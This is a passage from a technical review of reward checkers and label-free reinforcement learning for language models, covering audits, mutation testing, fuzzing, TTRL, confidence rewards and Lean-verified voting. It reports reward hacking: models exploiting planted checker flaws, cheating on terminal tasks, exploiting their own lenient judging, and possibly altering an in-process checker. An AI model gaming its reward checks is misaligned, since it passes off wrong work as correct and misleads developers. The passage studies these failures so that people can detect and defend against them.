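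Zouak and colleagues sampled 177 answers from trained models, and an author with graduate-level training in the relevant mathematics judged each one. The author agreed with 99 of the checkers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections, or 97.7 percent of the verdicts. They attribute none of the four disagreements to a faulty checker. This is a good result for code that nobody had reviewed line by line, but the sample is small. With two mistakes in 101 acceptances, the true share of wrong acceptances could be as high as 7 percent.

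The audit also leaves out most of the training data. The audited answers came from 201 test claims for which Gemini had supplied a counterexample that its own checker accepted. Of the 3,506 claims used in reinforcement learning, 2,318 had a working checker but no such counterexample. Some of those claims may be true, and their checkers had passed fewer tests.

After reinforcement learning with these checkers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found valid counterexamples to 50 percent of the test claims, up from 30 percent. The formula that turned the verdicts into a reward may have caused more undeserved reward than the checkers did. Zouak and colleagues wrote two versions of it. As printed, the simpler version gives full reward to any answer that violates the conclusion, even if it fails the other conditions, so it would reward 9 in the example. The model trained with this version violated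 the conclusion on 59 percent of the test claims but gave a true counterexample on only 50 percent. If the software followed the printed formula, about 15 percent of the test answers that would have earned full reward were wrong, even though the checker had identified the condition they failed.

### Testing a checker before training

The most direct way to test a checker is to run it on attempts whose correctness is already known, which gives estimates of its false positive rate f and its false negative rate n. If a checker rejects all of 300 randomly chosen wrong attempts, f is probably below 1 percent, since a checker with a higher rate would reject all 300 less than 5 percent of the time. The estimate applies only to attempts like those in the sample, so real model outputs, which Zouak and colleagues used, are better than invented examples. But a policy's outputs change as it learns, and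 Egashira and colleagues saw f rise almost to 1 during training, so a developer needs to repeat the test with new outputs as training continues.

A tester can easily make more correct answers by rewriting existing ones without changing their meaning, as Xin did. Wrong attempts take more thought to write, because the useful ones are nearly right.

*Mutation testing* produces such attempts by making small changes to a correct one. Program B in the earlier example is a *mutant* of program A, with one step removed. It passes the three original tests but fails the fourth. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests catch. Some changes have no effect on a program's behaviour, such as sorting in the opposite direction and then counting from the other end. No test can catch these, so including them would make every test suite look worse than it is. Du and colleagues therefore counted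 a mutant only if they had found a valid input on which it fails, and set aside 869 mutants for which they found none.

Mutation scores can also be used to measure how much each part of a repair helps. KernelBench-Verified, from another group, adds four hidden variations of each input and a stricter tolerance, and it catches 8.5 percentage points more faults than the original KernelBench. Du and colleagues found that the stricter tolerance accounts for 4.5 of these points and the input variations for 4.0. The variations rescale the numbers or reverse their signs but never change the input's size, so they can't reveal a program that drops the last incomplete block.

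Choosing inputs by the faults they reveal worked better. Du and colleagues caught 98.0 percent of the faults with two inputs per problem, one random and one chosen for that problem, compared with 83.1 percent for the official five. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, they caught 94.8 percent. This figure is fairer, although the same rules produced both halves.

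*Fuzzing* means running a program on many unusual inputs to see what goes wrong. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to checkers. He wrote a careless and a strict checker for each of three tasks, generated awkward responses and recorded where the two disagreed. He then repaired the careless checkers step by step.

| Task | Wrong responses accepted at first | Most effective repairs |
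|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | 100 of 120 | require a marked final answer (28 left), then compare numbers strictly (0 left) |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | check the argument values (from 374 to 187) |
| Short programs | 55 of 100 | ignore printed output (26 left), then add hidden tests (0 left) |

Ray planted flaws in the careless checkers, such as accepting the first number anywhere in a response, so their error rates are not evidence of how real checkers perform. The order of the repairs is more useful. For example, a test for contradictory final answers removed none of the false positives that remained after the previous repair.

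Ray also ran his responses through existing libraries. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten gave the right value in prose but lacked the marked final answer that the strict checker required, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer asked for. Jsonschema, a library that checks the structure of JSON data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it failed to parse any of them, and it would presumably have rejected correct calls in the same format too. A developer would notice this only if the fuzzing test included correct responses.

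To test whether rewards would lead a search to the planted flaws, Ray ran simple procedures that chose among ready-made responses. For arithmetic, 94 of 100 searches found an exploit within two attempts. One procedure reached an average reward of 0.97 even though only 15 percent of its responses were correct. Ray did not train a language model, and many of the ready-made responses already contained an exploit, so a real policy would probably take longer to find one.

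Fuzzing can produce invalid tests. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published fuzzing method for GPU programs from its description and found that it rejected correct programs 107 times, because its largest inputs made rounding differences exceed the tolerance. The remedy is to run every new input on a program known to be correct and discard the input if that program fails.

Language models can also do this search. Abrich cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which leading models saw only the task descriptions and found ways to cheat on 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks. The researchers then alternated between attacking the checkers and repairing them. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) automates the repair. One prompt has a model critique the checker's code, given lists of its false positives and false negatives. Another has a model write improved versions, preferably by replacing weak checks instead of adding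 new ones. To produce the lists, a person or trusted program must first determine which attempts are correct.

### Whether the author matters

The error rates in these studies do not show whether people or models write better checkers. Du and colleagues searched for faults in published checkers, as did Abrich, while Zouak and colleagues sampled ordinary answers, which are less likely to expose a rare fault. None of the studies made a fair comparison, which would have people and models write checkers for the same tasks, then test both sets against the same standard and train a policy on each.

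These cases show how much a trusted standard helps. Running the repair tests that a model wrote for Rajan on the gold patch was enough to reveal that most of them failed. The same check would catch mistakes in tests written by people. KernelBench's official check would have looked much weaker from the start if someone had tried it on a program that outputs only zeros.

Independence from the policy also matters because a model that writes both the program and the tests can make the same mistake in both. If it treats 5 as the second-largest distinct number in 3, 5, 5, it will write program B and a test that program B passes. Using a different model reduces this risk but may not remove it, because models learn from similar text. Even nanoda, the independently written Lean checker, shared a bug with Lean's kernel.

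The policy should also be unable to alter the checker. Zouak and colleagues' software evaluates the policy's answer, a line of Python, in the same process as the checker. They found no sign that their small model exploited this, but a more capable one might.

People still have to decide what a correct answer is. Testing cannot determine what the earlier function should return for the list 5, 5, and Lean's comparator cannot determine whether a trusted statement is the right one. A model can decide this too, but then the reward reflects the model's interpretation of the task. If the model has misunderstood the task, a checker that applies its interpretation perfectly will not detect the mistake.

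The reference that a checker compares against can also be wrong. When Du and colleagues extended their study to complete neural networks, they reran KernelBench's official reference programs in a more precise number format. For two problems, the two results differed by more than the benchmark's tolerance, so the checker could reject a program for being more accurate than the reference.

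## Training without a human-written answer or checker

Researchers have tried to do without human-written answer matchers, reference answers and even problems. Some of these methods perform nearly as well as ordinary training on reference answers. However, a policy rewarded only for the consistency or confidence of its answers tends to collapse during long training on a large set of problems.

| What supplies the reward | What it replaces | Human-made parts that remain |
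|---|---|---|
| The probability of the reference answer | the answer matcher | problems, reference answers |
| A majority vote among rollouts | the reference answers | problems, answer matcher |
| The model's own confidence | the reference answers and the matcher | problems |
| A majority vote confirmed by a Lean proof | the reference answers | problems, answer matcher, Lean's kernel and library |
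| Running code on problems the model wrote | the problems and the reference answers | the interpreter that runs the code |

Developers still measure the result of every one of these methods on tests with human-written answers.

### Removing the answer matcher

VeriFree and RLPR, two methods that Gupta and Joshi describe, keep the reference answer but do not compare it with the policy's answer. The policy writes its reasoning, and the software calculates the probability that the policy would continue with the reference answer. VeriFree uses this probability as the reward.

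Suppose the policy has counted the 36 outcomes of the dice problem and would now write "1/3" 80 percent of the time. An exact comparison would give this reasoning a reward of 1 in 80 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.8 on average. VeriFree gives it 0.8 every time, whichever answer the policy writes. The two rewards are equal on average if there is only one correct answer.

Like an exact comparison, VeriFree gives no credit for a correct answer written differently from the reference. If the policy would write "1/3" half the time and "one third" the other half, it is always right but earns a reward of only 0.5. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly.

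Long reference answers cause another problem, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If nine words have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.001, the product is about 0.0004. RLPR uses the mean of the probabilities instead, which is 0.81 in this example. On general questions, a correct response gets a higher RLPR score than a wrong one about 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a rule-based checker and 69 percent for a model-based one. These figures measure accuracy on finished responses, and the experiments by Huang and colleagues showed that such accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward works in training.

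### Removing the reference answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test without using its answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, has four steps:

1. The policy writes 64 rollouts for a question.
2. The software extracts their answers and takes the most common one as the *label*, the answer it will treat as correct.
3. A rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
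4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the 64 rollouts.

The policy votes again each time a question comes up, so the labels can improve as it learns.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on a graduate-level science test. On MATH-500, its scores during training stayed close to those of a run that used the test's real answers. The policy also learned to do better than its initial votes. On another set of competition problems, a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 points higher with a single attempt than the untrained model had with a majority vote over 16 attempts.

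Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3 percent of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, near the 3,072-token limit. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2 percent were correct. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably failing to finish or present its answers, and training on voted labels can correct that even if many of the labels are wrong. Even random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the labels may not account for that model's whole gain either.

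### Wrong labels and right rewards

At the start of training on the AIME, only 37 percent of the labels were correct, yet 92 percent of the rewards were. To see how this is possible, let m be the share of rollouts that give the most common answer and c the share that give the correct one. If the label is correct, every reward is right. If the label is wrong, the software wrongly rewards the share m and wrongly rejects the share c. All other rollouts are wrong and earn 0, as they should:

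reward accuracy with a wrong label = 1 − m − c

The untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6 percent of the total. The two figures from Zuo and colleagues imply that the rewards were about 87 percent accurate on problems with wrong labels, since 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.87 is about 0.92.

Zuo and colleagues call these correct zeros lucky hits and see them as the main reason that training works despite wrong labels. But reward accuracy is misleading here. Suppose that the label for the dice problem is 4/11 and that, of 64 rollouts, 8 end in 4/11, 2 in the correct answer, 1/3, and 54 in various other wrong answers. Those 54 rollouts correctly get zero, so 84 percent of the rewards are right. If GRPO used all 64 rollouts, however, those ending in 4/11 would get an advantage of +2.65 and the rest −0.38, including the two correct ones, so the update would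 promote the wrong answer. Youden's J is negative on every problem with a wrong label, because only wrong rollouts can get the reward. A likelier explanation is that training on problems with correct labels builds skills that carry over to other problems, while the mistakes promoted by wrong labels have less in common.

The lucky hits also disappear once the wrong answers agree. The table follows the dice problem as the policy moves towards 4/11.

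| Rollouts ending in 4/11 | Rollouts ending in 1/3 | Other wrong answers | Measured reward | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3% | 85% | 0.12 | 85% |
| 50% | 2% | 48% | 0.50 | 48% |
| 98% | 0% | 2% | 0.98 | 2% |

The measured reward equals m, so when the label is wrong, the reward rises almost exactly as fast as reward accuracy falls. It also rises towards 1 when the label is correct, so a developer without reference answers cannot tell from the reward alone whether the label is right.

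Sampling more rollouts helps only if the correct answer is already the most common one. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for that case. If there are K possible answers, G rollouts and a gap of Δ between the probabilities of the correct answer and its closest rival, then

chance of a wrong label ≤ (K − 1) × e^(−GΔ²/2)

When the correct answer is the model's most likely one, a majority vote can still pick a wrong label by chance. With ten possible answers, 64 rollouts and a gap of 40 percentage points between the correct answer and the next most likely, the probability of this is at most 5.4 percent. If a wrong answer is the most likely, however, more rollouts make the vote more likely to choose it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two causes of wrong labels because extra sampling reduces only the first.

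### Rewarding confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) does without a label altogether. Its method, Intuitor, runs GRPO with the policy's *self-certainty* as the reward. Before writing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the response:

self-certainty at one position = average over all words of log(1 / (V × probability of the word))

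Here V is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four words, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give 0.43, and 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent give 2.08. The reward needs no answer extraction, so it can apply to any prompt. But it does not measure whether the answer is right, so a rollout that reaches the wrong answer, 4/11, with concentrated probabilities can earn more than one that reaches the right answer, 1/3, with more even probabilities.

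### When training collapses

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such rewards keep working. The team, which includes several of TTRL's researchers, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's 17,000 or so mathematics problems, with labels from a majority vote. At first, the model did as well as one trained on reference answers, or better. Then its test scores and reward accuracy fell while the measured reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps.

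To find out whether better settings would prevent this, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of rollouts for five rewards. Performance eventually declined in nearly every configuration. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because each extra word lowers that probability. If each word has a probability of 0.99, a 10-word response gets a reward of 0.90 and a 100-word response gets 0.37. The two entropy-based rewards, which average the policy's uncertainty over the response, led to repetition because repeated text is easy to predict.

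He and colleagues explain the collapse mathematically. If p is the probability of the labelled answer and β is the strength of the drift penalty, then optimizing fully against a fixed label changes p to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 30 percent becomes 54 percent. Repeated updates push it towards 100 percent, whether the label is right or wrong. He and colleagues call this sharpening, because training only strengthens the model's existing preference. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy reward, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made its original answer more likely.

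The proof assumes that the label never changes. That is reasonable for one problem, but the assumption can fail when training on many, because learning from one problem changes the model's answers to others. This must be how the model in TTRL outperformed its own initial vote. It could also let mistakes spread from one problem to the next.

How soon training collapses depends on the model. With majority voting, reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed above 80 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. He et al. propose using the collapse step, at which reward accuracy drops below 1 percent, as a quick test of how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR. Across seven models, the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs. Measuring reward accuracy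 requires knowing the true rewards, although He et al. list the test as needing no reference answers.

A model can lose the ability to solve some problems during training even if its average score doesn't fall. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7 percent, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

### Why small problem sets survive

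He and colleagues also trained the model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. In another experiment, training on 40 competition problems without their answers improved scores on those problems and on the AIME without a collapse. This is consistent with the gains in TTRL, which also trains on small test sets.

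Their explanation is that a small set changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32. GRPO may also provide a simpler explanation. With 32 problems, the measured reward soon approached 1, meaning that nearly all rollouts for a problem agreed. GRPO produces no update when all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, so training largely stopped by itself.

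One experiment used 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer to each was wrong. After the first 100 steps, every label was wrong, but scores on the AIME and another competition set still improved. Correct labels cannot explain that improvement. As with random rewards, training may have reinforced habits that help on other problems, so a gain on a small set is weak evidence that the vote supplied useful answers.

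### Confirming the vote with a proof

An outside check on the labels can prevent much of this damage. In *JURY-RL* (2026), Chen, Fu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind xVerify, use Lean to check the most common answer among eight rollouts from the policy. Other software translates the problem and this answer into a formal statement and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the rollouts with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. Checking only one answer per problem reduces the computation needed.

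A missing proof does not show that an answer is wrong, because the translation or the search may have failed. When Lean finds no proof of the most common answer, a fallback called ResZero rewards the remaining answers according to how common they are. Suppose four rollouts end in 4/11, two in 1/3, one in 1/4 and one in 1/2, and Lean finds no proof for 4/11. With the published settings, the advantages are +1.46 for 1/3, −1.37 for 1/4 and 1/2, and −0.04 for 4/11. ResZero therefore mainly promotes the second most common answer in this example, which has not been proved either, although Chen and colleagues describe the method as penalizing the majority.

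They trained three models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language-model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote with Lean | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
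| Reference answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

On these averages, the vote with the Lean check matches reference answers. But for the 7-billion-parameter model, the tie depends on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, where the Lean version led by 4.9 points. On the five mathematics benchmarks, reference answers averaged 48.4 percent and the Lean version 46.9 percent. In a second comparison in the same paper, the Lean version led by 1.5 points in mathematics, so differences of this size are too small to rank the two methods.

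Another of the paper's experiments raises more doubt about the size of the gains. It rewarded the majority answer even when Lean found no proof, which by the paper's formula is the same reward as plain majority voting. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.2 percent, compared with 41.4 percent under plain majority voting. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score to rewarding unproved answers, but plain voting does that too. Either the two runs differed in some other way, or the results of such unstable training can vary by 7 points, which is more than the Lean check's lead over majority voting for any of the three models.

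The Lean check is still a better filter than the judge, with higher precision (84.5 percent against 75.9) but lower recall (88.0 percent against 96.1). The method depends on the quality of the translation, and on people for the problems, the kernel and Mathlib.

### Buying labels for a fifth of the problems

A developer can also pay people to answer some of the problems and use majority votes for the rest. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, asked which problems are worth the money. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update:

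value = square root of the sum of (true advantage − advantage from the vote)² over the group

If two of eight rollouts are correct and four share a wrong answer, the value is 5.0. If none of the eight is correct, the value falls to 2.8, because a correct label would then cancel a bad update but not provide a good one.

This value can be calculated only after someone has supplied the answer, so Wang and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the rollouts. They trained a second one to predict whether the vote is right. Their method, CARE, keeps the voted label for problems where the vote is probably right. Of the remaining problems, it buys labels for those with the highest predicted value and drops the rest from the update. The table shows the average on six mathematics benchmarks after training on DAPO's problems. The purchase was simulated, since the reference answers already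 existed.

| Labels used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Reference answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Reference answers for 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Reference answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed between 55 and 88 percent of the gap between majority votes and full reference answers, while labels for random problems hardly helped. Besides choosing which problems to label, CARE discards votes it rates as unreliable, whereas the random version trains on all of them. When Wang and colleagues removed the problems with voted labels from the random version, its results improved, even though this left only a fifth of the data. In a separate test, hiding only the wrong votes from the training software kept training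 stable. Much of CARE's benefit may therefore come from leaving out bad labels.

*DE-Venus* (2026) reports a similar result for GeoMin, a method that uses reference answers for 10 percent of the problems. GeoMin scored 47.9 percent on tests from the training domain, compared with 46.7 percent for training with all the reference answers and 42.7 percent for TTRL. This suggests that many of the reference answers were redundant, though the 1.2-point lead is too small to suggest that using fewer is better.

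### Letting the model set the problems

The methods described so far all need a supply of problems, but in systems such as R-Zero, one model writes problems and another solves them. R-Zero gives the first model the most reward when the solver is about 50 percent confident, which favours problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. But it grades the solver by majority vote, so the solver can still learn to agree on wrong answers.

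According to He and colleagues, the 2025 method Absolute Zero runs programs to create correct reference solutions and takes its only reward from tests, so people write neither the problems nor the solutions. For example, a model could write a program that counts how many of the 36 outcomes of two dice have a total divisible by n, and choose 3 as the input. The interpreter runs the program and returns 12. The model then has to predict this output from the program and the input, and the checker compares its prediction with 12.

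Even if the program contains a mistake, the interpreter's output is the correct answer to the question of what that program returns. If the program counted the eleven possible totals instead, for example, the correct answer would be 4. As with a mistranslated theorem in Lean, the problem still provides valid practice, though not necessarily in the skill its author intended. Unlike a majority vote, the interpreter's output does not depend on the policy's answers. However, this method works only for questions that running code can settle, and the interpreter cannot determine whether a problem is worth solving.

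He and colleagues also tested a reward that doesn't use an interpreter. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution is much easier than finding one. They had the policy judge its own solutions and used its verdicts as the reward. This worked much better than an entropy reward for models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the policy began to exploit its own lenient judging, then recovered and settled above 50 percent, while the true reward kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent with either of two judging prompts, but the base model learned with only one of them. He and colleagues count this as an external reward because the arithmetic is so easy to check. But the verdicts still come from the model being trained, and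 success on a puzzle that a short program can check exactly is limited evidence for tasks where no such program exists.
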